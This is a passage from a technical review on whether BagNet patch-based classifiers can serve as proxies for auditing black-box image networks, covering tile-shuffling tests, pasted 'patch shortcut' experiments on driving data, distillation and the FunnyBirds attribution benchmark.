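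They therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid of tiles and shuffled them. A 3 by 3 grid (tiles about 75 pixels wide) breaks up the whole object, and a 6 by 6 grid (about 37 pixels) also breaks up its parts. To weaken texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps most edges. The table shows accuracy as a percentage of each network's accuracy on the original images. The test used 800 images in 16 categories. Most of the images were chosen because a ResNet-50 classified them with high confidence.

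| | 75-pixel tiles | 37-pixel tiles | Smoothed texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% |
| ConvNeXt | 93.8% | 60.6% | 91.0% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% |
| Swin | 92.4% | 71.3% | 90.6% |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% |
| Humans | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% |

ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional network, Swin is a vision transformer, and CLIP is a model trained on images paired with text. The ResNet-50 with basic training lost about a fifth of its accuracy without fine texture, but almost three quarters when the tiles were small. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape.

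This is weaker evidence against using BagNets as proxies than it may seem. A beak and a patch of feathers both fit into 33 pixels, so a BagNet can use local shape as well as texture, and many of its strongest ImageNet patches did show object parts. The small tiles would also split most of the patches a BagNet uses. Only about 3% of BagNet-33's patches lie entirely within one 37-pixel tile, while about 44% lie within one 75-pixel tile. ResNet-50's large loss with the smaller tiles is therefore expected if it used features of roughly that size, and does not show that the network needs the shape of the whole object.

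The newer networks' results are harder to interpret. These networks kept 60% to 76% of their accuracy when the tiles were small, but that doesn't necessarily mean they use even smaller features, since people, who do use overall shape, also kept 76%. The experiment measures which information a network can do without, and a network may use the whole object when it is visible and rely on parts when it isn't. Burgert and colleagues note that some of the newer networks may also have an advantage because they were trained on similarly altered images, such as ones with squares blanked out.

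### Patch labels in ordinary networks

In *CNNs Avoid Curse of Dimensionality by Learning on Patches*, Madala, Chandrasekaran and Bunk (2022) make the stronger claim that ordinary convolutional networks learn to label patches even though their training labels describe whole images. They argue that this explains how the networks learn from so few images, since small patches have far fewer dimensions than whole images and each image contains many of them.

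One study trained standard networks on random patches, each labelled with the class of its whole image, and classified each test image by averaging the logits of all its patches. BagNets, by contrast, learn only from the average over all of an image's patches. A ResNet-50 trained on individual ImageNet patches reached a top-1 accuracy of 66.5% with 64-pixel patches and 74.7% with 128-pixel patches, compared with 78.4% when trained on full images. On CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide, a smaller ResNet reached 84.2% with 8-pixel patches.

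These accuracies show that patches contain enough information for the task, as BagNets had already shown. The evidence about ordinary networks comes from heatmaps. To make them, Madala and colleagues fed 32-pixel crops one at a time to a ResNet-50 trained on whole images and arranged the logits in a grid. The heatmaps looked much like those of a ResNet-50 trained on 96-pixel patches, including for images that the networks misclassified.

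Madala and colleagues judged the similarity of the heatmaps by eye and did not measure it. Even a perfect match would show only that the ordinary network can score an isolated crop, not that it adds up such scores when it sees the whole image. One of their examples is evidence against this. For a photograph labelled "keyboard", the two networks had similar heatmaps for each class, but the patch-trained network answered "desk" and the ordinary one "desktop computer". Madala and colleagues suspect that the ordinary network combines the patches in a more complicated way than averaging, which a BagNet cannot reproduce.

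The auditor can use the crops to make another kind of heatmap that requires only queries to the full network. It shows that network's own response to each patch, though a classifier trained on whole photographs may behave oddly on a 32-pixel crop.

### Arrangement in newer networks

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that a network can pass only by using the arrangement of parts. The test uses pairs of pictures made with an image generator. Both pictures in a pair contain the same 16 square pieces, arranged to form, for example, a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. A network scores a point only if it recognises both pictures. With nine categories, random guessing succeeds on about 1.2% of pairs.

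| Network | Pairs recognised |
|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 2.8% |
| BagNet-17 | 1.4% |
| BagNet-33 | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labels | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 77.8% |

DINOv2 is a transformer trained on unlabelled images, and SigLIP was trained on images paired with text. The two ViT-B/16 networks have the same basic design and similar accuracy on ImageNet (76.4% and 75.0%), but one recognises more than three times as many pairs as the other. Accuracy and architecture are therefore weak predictors of how much a network uses arrangement.

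The ResNet-50 is much closer to the BagNets than to SigLIP. Doshi and colleagues also found that, even in its last layer, the ResNet-50 represented two pictures with the same pieces but different objects more similarly than two pictures of the same kind of object with different pieces. In EVA-CLIP, another model trained on images and text, this order reversed in the later layers.

Long-range attention appears to explain the high scores. When Doshi and colleagues let patches in DINOv2's middle layers attend only to others within two steps, the score fell sharply. Blocking attention to those nearby patches instead made little difference. The label-trained ViT-B/16 depended less on distant patches.

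These scores come from few images. All the scores in the table are consistent with a test of 72 pairs, in which BagNet-33 would have recognised 4 pairs and ResNet-50 12. The images are also generated paintings with a black paint texture. This style may be easier for models like SigLIP, which learned from a wider range of images than ImageNet contains, so familiarity with it could explain some of the gap.

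Other results also suggest that being a transformer is not enough to make a network look at the whole object. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tested how well models recognise objects from fragments of their outlines. Among models trained only on standard ImageNet, convolutional networks averaged 32.5% and vision transformers 31.2%, but the difference was not significant. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation*, trained a ViT-B/16 only on images whose patches had been shuffled. It still reached 79.1% on ordinary ImageNet images, about 5 percentage points less than with normal training.

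A transformer that ignores the order of its patches is still not a BagNet, because attention lets distant patches interact. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) discusses extra tokens, called registers, that hold information about the whole image. If a large vision transformer's classification draws on them, it may be harder to trace back to particular patches.

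### Do heatmaps carry over between networks?

In the closest thing to a modern masking test, Jiang and colleagues made heatmaps with one network and tested them on another. They blurred 5,000 ImageNet images, restored each image's pixels in the order given by the first network's heatmap, and measured how quickly the second network became confident in the right class.

Heatmaps from older convolutional networks (VGG-19 and a ResNet-50 with basic training) worked well on every type of network, including transformers. Heatmaps from ConvNeXt worked noticeably worse on the older networks. Jiang and colleagues infer that the older networks use fewer features, and that these are more likely to be a subset of the features newer networks use.

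If the same is true of BagNets, whose features are even more limited, their bright patches would often matter to newer networks as well. An auditor could then use these patches as candidates to test, but would miss many other features. But the experiment did not include a BagNet. Restoring pixels also shows only that a region helps the second network recognise the object, and the network may normally rely on something else.

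A second experiment suggests that, in some respects, newer networks are at least as similar to BagNets as older ones are. Jiang and colleagues divided images into 49 squares, each 32 pixels wide, and searched for the smallest sets of squares that preserved 90% of a network's confidence when the rest of the image was blurred. They then removed squares from these sets and counted the smaller sets that still preserved at least half of the network's confidence. ResNet-50 had about 297 of these smaller sets per image, the transformer Swin-T about 7,268 and ConvNeXt-T about 5,360.

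ResNet-50 thus tended to lose confidence abruptly when a few squares disappeared, as if its prediction depended on the combination. The newer networks lost confidence more gradually, which is closer to how a BagNet adds up evidence. The difference came mainly from the type of normalisation, not attention. Switching from layer normalisation to batch normalisation reduced the count by about 80% in both ConvNeXt and Swin. Transformers trained on a convolutional network's outputs also behaved more like ResNet-50.

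### Which networks a BagNet can stand in for

A BagNet is most plausible as a proxy for VGG-16 and similar convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, or on other photographs that can be classified from local details about as well. ResNet-50 with basic training is also a reasonable candidate, since BagNet heatmaps located regions that mattered to it and it makes little use of how the parts of an image are arranged. The case is weaker for ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169, which kept more of their confidence when the patches that contributed most to the BagNets' predictions were removed.

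For ConvNeXt and for transformers trained on labels, the indirect evidence is mixed. A BagNet may find some of the patches these models use, but it can't show how the models combine them. It is a poor choice for models like DINOv2 and SigLIP, and for any network whose training made local texture unreliable, because they use wider shape, which a BagNet leaves out. No one appears to have repeated the 2019 masking test on vision transformers or other current models, so these judgements are provisional.

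An auditor can run a version of the masking test without knowing which kind of network the supplier used. For each image, the auditor records the network's score for the original, for a copy with the BagNet's highest-ranked squares covered, and for a copy with the same number of randomly chosen squares covered on the same object. Testing 1,000 images takes 3,000 queries, about as many as five occlusion heatmaps require. If covering the BagNet's squares lowers the score no more than covering the random ones, the BagNet's heatmaps are a poor guide to that network.

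## Can a BagNet find shortcuts that another network has learned?

The patches that matter most to a BagNet often show the object itself, but an auditor may care more about patches that should not matter. A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but has no semantic connection to the task. Rosenzweig and colleagues give the examples of a classifier that recognised horses from copyright tags on photographs and models that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays from hospital-specific details outside the lungs. A network that relies on a shortcut can do very well on test images from the same source and fail on others. Their 2021 experiment tested whether a BagNet can find such shortcuts in a separately trained network.

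### The driving data

The experiment uses A2D2, a dataset of traffic scenes from the carmaker Audi. Each image comes with a segmentation mask, which records what every pixel shows. Rosenzweig and colleagues used the masks to label an image "car" if cars fill at least 2% of it and "no car" if they fill 0.3% or less, and they discarded the images in between. They shrank the images to 100 by 160 pixels. At that size, 0.3% is 48 pixels, so a "no car" image may still contain a small, distant car.

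The team trained the networks only on the yes-or-no labels and held back the masks to check later what a suspicious patch contains. They chose such a simple task because training on the full masks would have left no independent annotation for this check.

The team used a ResNet-50 as the black box, relying only on its outputs, and a BagNet-17 as the proxy. Both were trained with nearly the same settings and reached accuracies of 0.9748 and 0.9695, respectively. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of cars found with the share of "car" answers that are right, were 0.9556 and 0.9455. If "car" is the positive class, these scores and the accuracies imply that somewhat more than a quarter of the test images count as "car", so always answering "no car" would be right a little over 70% of the time. Both networks do far better than that, and their scores are close enough to make a BagNet a plausible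 proxy.

### Finding and pasting patches

The search starts with the BagNet's 11-by-18-cell "car" heatmap for each test image. Rosenzweig and colleagues keep a patch if its "car" logit is among the highest 1% in the test set and the mask shows no car in it. They call these "patch shortcuts". Many show vegetation, buildings or obstacles such as trash cans, and one of the published examples shows a curb. Many also contain edges. Most come from two triangular areas on either side of the road.

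The team ranks patches by the "car" logit alone, although the difference between the two logits is a better guide (see Section 3). This probably matters little with only two classes, because training pushes the two logits in opposite directions.

To test a patch, the team pastes a copy of it at each of the 198 grid positions in the same image, one at a time, and submits each altered image to the black box. An insertion succeeds if it makes the network wrongly classify the image as "car". At one position the patch replaces itself, so at most 197 insertions can succeed. The team uses images that at least one of the two networks correctly classified as "no car".

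For the BagNet, one can estimate what a successful insertion requires. Let $d(x_i)$ be the "car" logit of patch $i$ minus its "no car" logit. Pasting patch $p$ over patch $i$ changes the difference between the image's two logits by about

$$\frac{d(p) - d(x_i)}{198}.$$

If "no car" leads by 0.1, the pasted patch has to score 19.8 higher than the one it replaces. A single patch can therefore change the answer only if it is very strong or the BagNet was already close to answering "car". This estimate ignores changes in the scores of up to 24 neighbouring patches that the pasted square also overlaps. No such formula exists for the ResNet-50, so the auditor has to query it.

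### What the black box did

The first table shows how often each network answered "car". All other answers were "no car".

| Network | True class | Original images | With pasted patch shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-17 | No car | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| BagNet-17 | Car | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-50 | No car | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| ResNet-50 | Car | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The pasted patches doubled the black box's rate of false alarms. The images with real cars hardly changed, as one would expect, since both networks already answered "car" for nearly all of them. (The stated selection rule would exclude images with cars, so the table probably covers a somewhat wider set.)

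The black box also wrongly reports a car in 10% of the original images, which contain patches that mislead the BagNet. Its accuracy and F1 score imply a rate of at most about 3.5% across all "no car" test images, so it makes this mistake nearly three times as often when such a patch is present. This does not prove that the patch causes the mistakes, because these images may be hard for other reasons, such as a distant car.

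The second table gives the number of successful insertions per image, out of 198, for patches from 96 images. It compares the patch shortcuts with three alternatives: random patches without cars from the same images, the shortcuts with all pixels replaced by the patch's average colour, and the shortcuts with their pixels shuffled.

| Pasted patch | BagNet-17, mean | BagNet-17, median | ResNet-50, mean | ResNet-50, median |
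|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch shortcut | 67.42 | 28.50 | 20.59 | 17.00 |
| Random "no car" patch | 10.65 | 1.00 | 11.86 | 7.00 |
| Patch shortcut, average colour | 16.84 | 3.50 | 7.98 | 1.67 |
| Patch shortcut, shuffled pixels | 12.24 | 1.00 | 5.27 | 1.25 |

The shortcuts transfer to the black box, but much of their strength is specific to the BagNet. On the black box, patch shortcuts succeeded at about 10% of positions and random patches at 6%. Random patches therefore account for 58% of the effect, and the BagNet's choice of patch accounts for the other 42%. Choosing the patch added about 57 successful insertions per image on the BagNet itself, but fewer than nine on the black box, or about 15% as many.

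The altered patches test whether the patch's content matters or only the disturbance that any pasted square causes. Averaging the colour removed 61% of the successful insertions on the black box, and shuffling the pixels removed 74%, so most of the effect depends on what the patch shows. Rosenzweig and colleagues describe the remaining effect of edges and other artefacts as minor, which seems to understate it, since a plain square achieves 39% of the full effect.

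It is also unclear how demanding the random baseline was. The team took the random patches "from the 50% logit quantile", which could mean above the median or close to it. If they came from the upper half, some would have been fairly strong evidence for "car", and the comparison would understate the value of the BagNet's choice. The study reports no margins of error, and because the 96 images come from filmed drives, they may show far fewer than 96 different scenes.

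### Where a patch works

The patches changed the black box's prediction most often when the team pasted them low in the image, where cars on the road usually appear. They had the most effect in the lower left, where the oncoming lane is, and almost none above street level.

A BagNet cannot predict this, because it gives a patch the same score wherever it appears, and it may even suggest the opposite. In the four-patch example from Section 2, the wheel had a difference of 6, the sky −2 and the road 1. Pasting the wheel over the sky would therefore raise the sum by 8, but pasting it over the road would raise it by only 5. The black box apparently combines what a patch shows with where it is, and the auditor learns this only from the queries.

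Averaging over all positions also makes the success rates look low. If every success had fallen in the lowest five rows of the grid (90 positions), patch shortcuts would have succeeded there about 23% of the time and random patches about 13%. Rosenzweig and colleagues found that patch shortcuts worked in a wider range of positions than random patches, which supports their view that the black box responds to what these patches show.

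### Second copies, look-alikes and a missing control

Each test image already contains the shortcut, so pasting usually adds a second copy. Suppose the black box raises its "car" score if it detects at least one trash can, just as either wheel is enough for the network in Section 4. A second trash can would then not change the score, and the test would miss the shortcut. Pasting the patch into images without trash cans would measure the effect of the first copy and show whether the patch also raises the score outside its own scene.

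*Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) tests patches in this way. Its method, SNAFUE, searches for natural images that make an ImageNet classifier mistake one class for another when pasted into a photograph. It first generates artificial patches that cause the mistake, then searches 265,457 natural images for those that produce the most similar activity in the classifier's next-to-last layer. It pastes the 300 closest candidates into 50 photographs of the original class at random positions and keeps the ten that most raise confidence in the wrong class. One search found that pictures of cats can make the classifier mistake photocopiers for printers.

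The team ran this search on 5,000 pairs of easily confused classes. Of the 50,000 natural patches the search produced, 6.9% had a success rate of at least 50%. As a control, the team pasted patches cut from the centres of photographs of the wrong class, so a patch meant to suggest "printer" showed a real printer. After the same amount of screening, 10.4% of these patches reached that success rate.

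The driving study lacks a control of this kind. Its patch shortcuts changed the black box's answer at an average of 20.59 of 198 positions. That would be close to the most one could expect if a 17-pixel piece of a real car changed the answer at 25 positions, but modest if it did so at 100.

SNAFUE needs the full network's internal values, which the auditor does not have. But the auditor could combine the two methods by using a BagNet to find several hundred candidate patches, then screening them by querying the full network. Rosenzweig and colleagues report the average result for the BagNet's candidates without screening. Their published example patches are among those that worked best on the full network, so they look more convincing than a typical candidate would.

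Casper and colleagues distinguish mistakes caused by biased data from mistakes caused by how the network represents images. Only the first kind involves a shortcut in the strict sense, but a successful patch could reveal either. Young children make their classifier mistake a tandem bicycle for a tricycle, presumably because children often appear with tricycles in the training photographs. Black and white birds make it predict "killer whale" because of their appearance. In the driving data, a curb might count as evidence for "car" because cars park next to curbs, while a building's window might resemble a car window when the network sees only 17 by 17 pixels. The pasting test doesn't separate the two cases, but the auditor has the training data, and counting how often curbs appear in images with and without cars could help tell them apart. The distinction matters because better-balanced data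 might remove the first problem but not the second.

### The cost of a search

Testing one patch at every position takes 198 queries, about as many as an occlusion heatmap on the same grid. Testing every patch of one image this way would take 39,204 queries. The BagNet saves queries by helping the auditor choose which patches to test.

An auditor could also choose candidate patches from an occlusion heatmap of the full network, which takes 199 queries per image. Testing one patch at every position would bring the total to almost 400, so using the BagNet instead would save about half of the queries. It would save a larger share if the auditor tested fewer positions. With 20 random positions per patch, the BagNet route takes 21 queries per image, including one for the original, and the occlusion route takes 219. For a success rate of 10% averaged over 96 images, sampling positions would add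 a standard error of at most about 0.7 percentage points.

Rosenzweig and colleagues compared the BagNet's choices only with random ones, so it is unknown whether occlusion would find better candidates. Occlusion is more direct when the black box has already made a mistake, because a single heatmap shows which region the wrong answer depends on. A BagNet is more useful for finding weaknesses that have not yet caused a mistake.

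The method also requires a way to tell what a patch shows. Few data sets have a mask for every image, so Rosenzweig and colleagues suggest grouping the BagNet's strongest patches by similarity and having a person look through the groups.

### Shortcuts outside a single patch

A search based on patches misses shortcuts that combine distant details, and it also misses those that depend on position. *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (2023) mentions an experiment by Malhotra and Bowers in which convolutional networks told object categories apart solely by the location of a single pixel. A BagNet would receive the pixel but almost no information about its location.

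The same work repeats an earlier observation that saliency maps can explain only spatial shortcuts, which are tied to particular regions of the image. Suppose most of the images with cars were taken on sunny days. Brightness would then add a little evidence for "car" to every patch, and no group of patches would stand out. The 99% threshold selects for concentrated evidence, so it could easily miss such a cue even if the BagNet had learned it.

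The experiment covers only one black box, and networks can differ greatly in how strongly they rely on the same shortcut. *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023) added a transparent watermark, which many networks associate with the class "carton", to ImageNet's validation images. ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while the average drop across the tested models was 10.7 points. Models of all kinds, including large ones, relied on the watermark to some extent. This supports the assumption behind proxies that networks with different designs can learn the same shortcut, but because the strength of the effect varies, a result for one ResNet-50 does not show how strongly another network would respond.

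The yes-or-no task may also have made transfer easier. A patch that suggests "car" has to outscore only one other class, whereas on ImageNet it would have to outscore 999. When Casper and colleagues tried to make their classifier mistake clothing for traffic objects, only one of 1,000 natural patches worked in at least half of the photographs.

### Training the proxy on the black box's answers

Rosenzweig and colleagues expect that more shortcuts would transfer if the BagNet learned from the black box directly, instead of sharing only its task and training data. The usual way to do this is distillation, in which a "student" network trains to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher". With a true label $y$, student probabilities $p_s$, and teacher and student logits $z_t$ and $z_s$, a common form of the training loss is

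$$L = (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{CE}}(y, p_s) + \alpha T^2 L_{\text{KL}}\big(\sigma(z_t/T),\, \sigma(z_s/T)\big).$$

The first term penalises the student for disagreeing with the label and the second for disagreeing with the teacher, while $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Here $\sigma$ is the softmax function, and the temperature $T$ makes its probabilities less extreme. The auditor does not need the teacher's logits for this, because its probabilities $P_c$ are enough to calculate the softened ones:

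$$\sigma(z_t/T)_c = \frac{P_c^{1/T}}{\sum_j P_j^{1/T}}.$$

Suppose the black box scores "no car" 10 points higher than "car" on an empty road, but only 2 points higher on a street with trash cans. Both images have the same label, but at a temperature of 4 the black box's probability of "car" is 0.08 for the first and 0.38 for the second. A distilled BagNet would learn to give the second image a higher "car" score, and the extra evidence would have to come from some of its patches, perhaps those showing the trash cans. But if the black box had responded to the layout of the whole street, the BagNet would still have to attribute the difference to individual patches, which is the problem Rudin described with COMPAS.

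Distillation takes one query per training image. For the driving data this would be at most about 33,000 queries, the same number needed for 166 occlusion heatmaps. The training images may not be the best ones to use, however, because after 150 rounds of training the black box probably classifies nearly all of them correctly and with high confidence. Its outputs would therefore add little to the labels. Its outputs on new images would reveal more of its mistakes.

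Other researchers have already distilled black boxes, some in order to explain them. *Aligning Logits Generatively for Principled Black Box Knowledge Distillation* (2024) presents a method that works whether the teacher returns probabilities or only labels. Hoang, Hong and colleagues, in *AID*, help an institution such as a hospital distil a model on someone else's server into a transparent local one, by choosing the most useful queries within a budget. Hua, Ge and Zhang (2024), in *Interpret the Predictions of Deep Networks via Re-Label Distillation*, explain one prediction at a time. They generate many variations of an image, check which ones change the black box's answer, and train a linear student to predict this. Wan and colleagues list two further methods, ELUDE and IA-ViT, and describe distillation as a pragmatic route to faithful explanations. None of these methods uses a BagNet as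 the student, and nobody appears to have distilled a black box into one.

A distilled student may not resemble its teacher closely. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) found that students often make very different predictions from their teachers, even when the student has the capacity to match the teacher exactly. A BagNet lacks that capacity whenever the teacher combines distant parts of the image.

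Teachers pass on some of their biases to their students. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) describes a student that classified gender from faces about equally well across racial groups. After it learned from a teacher that did worse on one group, its accuracy rose overall, but less on that group. *What is Left After Distillation?* (2024) compared teachers and students class by class and found that students came closer to their teachers' biases at higher temperatures. An auditor who distils a proxy might therefore capture more of the original network's biases by using a high temperature.

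However, students can also rely on shortcuts that their teachers avoid. *Debiased Distillation by Transplanting the Last Layer* (2023) started with teachers trained to ignore a misleading correlation and found that ordinary distillation often produced biased students when the training data contained that correlation. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) reports that distillation generally weakens a teacher's resistance to such correlations, though the effect varies between types of bias. *Using Early Readouts to Mediate Featural Bias in Distillation* (2023) cites earlier research suggesting that small compressed models tend to rely on misleading correlations to achieve average accuracy close to that of larger ones. A BagNet would probably be even more prone to this, since it cannot use overall shape. A distilled BagNet could therefore still produce many false candidates, which the auditor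 would have to eliminate with queries.

It is also unclear how far a student's heatmaps depend on its teacher. Czufarow and Babin (2026), in *Transferring Visual Explanations*, distilled three large networks into four small ones and measured how well the students' heatmaps matched the outlines of objects. For the student ResNet-34, the scores were nearly the same whichever network had taught it. If this held for BagNets, a distilled proxy's heatmap would reveal little about the particular black box it was trained to imitate. But two heatmaps can overlap equally well with an object while highlighting different parts of it, and the study did not compare the students' heatmaps with their teachers'. The students also started from weights pretrained on ImageNet and learned from the teacher for only 15 rounds, which may have been too short for large differences to develop.

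One can instead train the student to match the teacher's explanations as well as its outputs. In *Good Teachers Explain* (2024), this raised a small transformer's agreement with its convolutional teacher from 70.1% to 71.8%. An auditor of a black-box teacher has no access to its internal explanations and would have to use occlusion heatmaps, which take 199 queries per training image on the driving data's grid.

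It is therefore plausible that distillation improves transfer, but this is untested for BagNets. A fairly simple test would be to distil a second BagNet from the same ResNet-50, repeat the pasting test, and see whether the new BagNet's patches succeed at more than 20.59 positions on average. No one seems to have repeated the original study either, on this data set or another.

### Training a network to differ from a BagNet

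Researchers have also used BagNets to represent a type of shortcut instead of a particular network. *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (2019) introduces ReBias, which uses a small BagNet to represent reliance on local texture and trains a ResNet-18 to learn cues beyond those the BagNet captures. On a test that gives more weight to unusual combinations of texture and class, ReBias raised the ResNet-18's accuracy from 88.8% to 90.5%. *General Greedy De-bias Learning* (2021) similarly uses a simpler network with small receptive fields to capture misleading background colours in images of handwritten digits.

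ReBias offers some indirect support for using BagNets as proxies. Steering the ResNet-18 away from the local cues used by the BagNet improved its performance by 1.7 percentage points, but should have helped little if the ResNet-18 had not relied on the same cues. This suggests that the two networks shared some misleading cues, though it does not show which patches contained them.

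## How do BagNet heatmaps score when the right answer is known?

An auditor who suspects that a network uses a shortcut can paste that feature into an image and check how the network's output changes. Grading a whole heatmap is harder, because nobody knows in advance how much each region of a photograph should contribute to the output. A heatmap that highlights the car may look convincing even if the network relied on the road.

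In deletion tests, such as the one Brendel and Bethge ran with their BagNet maps, the score may fall only because the altered image looks strange (Section 4). Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, add that such tests cannot compare maps from different networks, because the size of the fall also depends on how confident each network tends to be. An earlier remedy, ROAR, retrains the network on images without the highest-ranked pixels, so that such images no longer look strange to it. But this produces a different network for each heatmap method, and the shape of the deleted area can reveal the class, as a bird-shaped hole would.

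Two benchmarks avoid these problems. Both train the networks on images with missing pieces, and choose those pieces without looking at any heatmap.

### Birds made of five parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, built a data set of computer-generated birds. Each bird has a neutral body and five parts, chosen from 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 pairs of feet, 6 pairs of wings and 9 tails. They randomly chose 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations as species. The data set has 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with varied lighting, viewpoints and background objects. A human expert identified 97.4% of the test birds.

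In half of the training images, the team randomly removed between zero and five parts. A bird with missing parts may fit several species, so its label gives equal probability to every species that has all the remaining parts. When a test removes a tail and leaves ordinary background in its place, the image resembles those the network was trained on.

To grade a heatmap, the benchmark adds up the values inside each part's outline and uses the five totals to measure three qualities.

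Completeness is the degree to which a map marks all the parts that matter and no others. A part counts as marked if its share of the map's total exceeds a set threshold. The benchmark tests whether the marked parts are enough to identify the species, whether keeping only these parts preserves the network's answer, and whether removing them changes it. It also penalises maps that mark parts or background objects whose removal lowers the logit by less than 5%.

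Contrastivity measures how much maps for different classes differ in the right places. Suppose the bird shares its beak and feet with one other species and its wings and tail with another. The first species' map should give more weight to the beak and feet than the second's does, and less to the wings and tail. Random maps would score about 0.5. The arbitrary shift described in Section 3 would cancel out, because it affects every class equally and the test compares two maps at the same place.

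Correctness is the degree to which a map ranks the parts by their actual effect. The benchmark removes one part at a time and records how far the logit falls. For $T$ test images, the score is

$$\text{SD} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \rho\big(a_t, \Delta_t\big),$$

where SD stands for single deletion, $a_t$ lists the heatmap totals of the five parts and $\Delta_t$ lists the falls in the logit. The Spearman correlation $\rho$ compares two rankings. For five parts without ties it equals $1 - \sum d^2/20$, where $d$ is the difference between a part's two ranks. A map that swaps the first part with the third and the fourth with the fifth has $\sum d^2 = 10$ and $\rho = 0.5$, so it scores 0.75. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average.

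### BagNet's result

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method, and BagNet-33 had the highest overall score. The table compares its result with some of the others. Grad-CAM, a relative of class activation maps, weights the grids of a late layer by their gradients. LIME runs the network on many altered copies of an image and fits a simple model to the outputs.

| Network | Heatmap | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Overall |
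|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | Its own | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| VGG-16 | Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| ViT-B/16 | LRP for transformers | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| B-cos ResNet-50 | Its own | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated gradients | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| VGG-16 | RISE | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| ViT-B/16 | RISE | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
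| ResNet-50 | RISE | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| VGG-16 | LIME | 0.91 | undefined | undefined | 0.30 |
| ViT-B/16 | LIME | 0.90 | undefined | undefined | 0.30 |
| ResNet-50 | LIME | 0.86 | undefined | undefined | 0.29 |

LIME's overall scores are misleading because they include placeholder zeros for correctness and contrastivity. In this experiment, LIME marked each region only as important or unimportant, so its maps contain no ranking to test. Its completeness score is close to BagNet's.

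BagNet came first because it did well in all three categories, though integrated gradients on VGG-16 had higher completeness and RISE on ViT-B/16 had higher correctness. Its lead over the runners-up is small. When Hesse and colleagues trained some of the other networks a second time, the overall score changed by up to 0.039, about as much as that lead.

Correctness was weak for every method. BagNet's score of 0.76 corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.52, and RISE's score of 0.56 on ResNet-50 corresponds to 0.12. Hesse and colleagues suggest that existing methods may find the important areas without ranking them reliably, or that a heatmap may be too simple a description of what these networks do.

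### Why an exact heatmap scores below 1

A BagNet's heatmap can get an imperfect correctness score even though it is part of the model's own calculation, because deletion, like occlusion in Section 4, measures only how much evidence disappears. Suppose the patches around a bird's eye have a logit of 6 for its species, mostly because they also show the beak. Removing the eye would lower their logit only to 5, while removing the tail would lower the logit of the patches around it from 4 to 0. The heatmap ranks the eye above the tail and deletion ranks it far below, but both rankings are accurate because they measure different things.

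A small eye, like the car badge in Section 3, can also brighten cells well outside its outline, and the benchmark does not count this evidence toward the eye. A large wing collects more of the map's total simply because it covers more pixels.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), argues that attributions in general have meaning only relative to the mathematical assumptions that define them, such as the choice of reference image. A map can therefore get a low correctness score because it is wrong or because it measures something other than the effect of a deletion.

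How a map is read can affect its score as much as the map itself. ProtoPNet, a network that compares parts of an image with stored examples, had the lowest correctness of any method with a ranking, 0.24. *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks* (2024) drew ProtoPNet's explanations more precisely and obtained 0.73, although most of the completeness measures fell. BagNet heatmaps also depend on a convention for spreading patch logits over pixels, so BagNet's score of 0.76 might change under a different convention.

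### Does FunnyBirds favour additive networks?

Each species is a set of separate parts, and a network can identify it by adding up evidence for each part. BagNet-33's test accuracy was perfect to two decimal places, so using small patches did not measurably reduce its accuracy here. The benchmark also judges parts one at a time. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes the network processes each part individually, which real networks need not do. They suggest that BagNet's more independent processing may explain its high score.

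The choice of species makes this more important. For any species, only 21 of the other 2,591 combinations differ in exactly one part, so on average only about $49 \times 21/2591 \approx 0.4$ of the other 49 species do. A bird with one part removed therefore still fits only its own species at least 92% of the time. A full network can learn that any of several groups of parts is enough, like the network in Section 4 that needs only one of two wheels. Removing a single part might then barely change the species' logit, and the ranking of five tiny changes would be mostly noise. In a BagNet, a part far from the others always contributes the same amount, so removing it has a clearer effect.

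All the general-purpose methods scored higher on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50. This fits this explanation because VGG-16 combines distant regions less, but the two networks also differ in many other ways.

I would not call this a flaw in the benchmark, since additive networks really are easier to describe with a heatmap.

 But the birds cannot show how a BagNet does when classification depends on more than separate local details, and for that one needs photographs.

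### Sixteen squares on ImageNet

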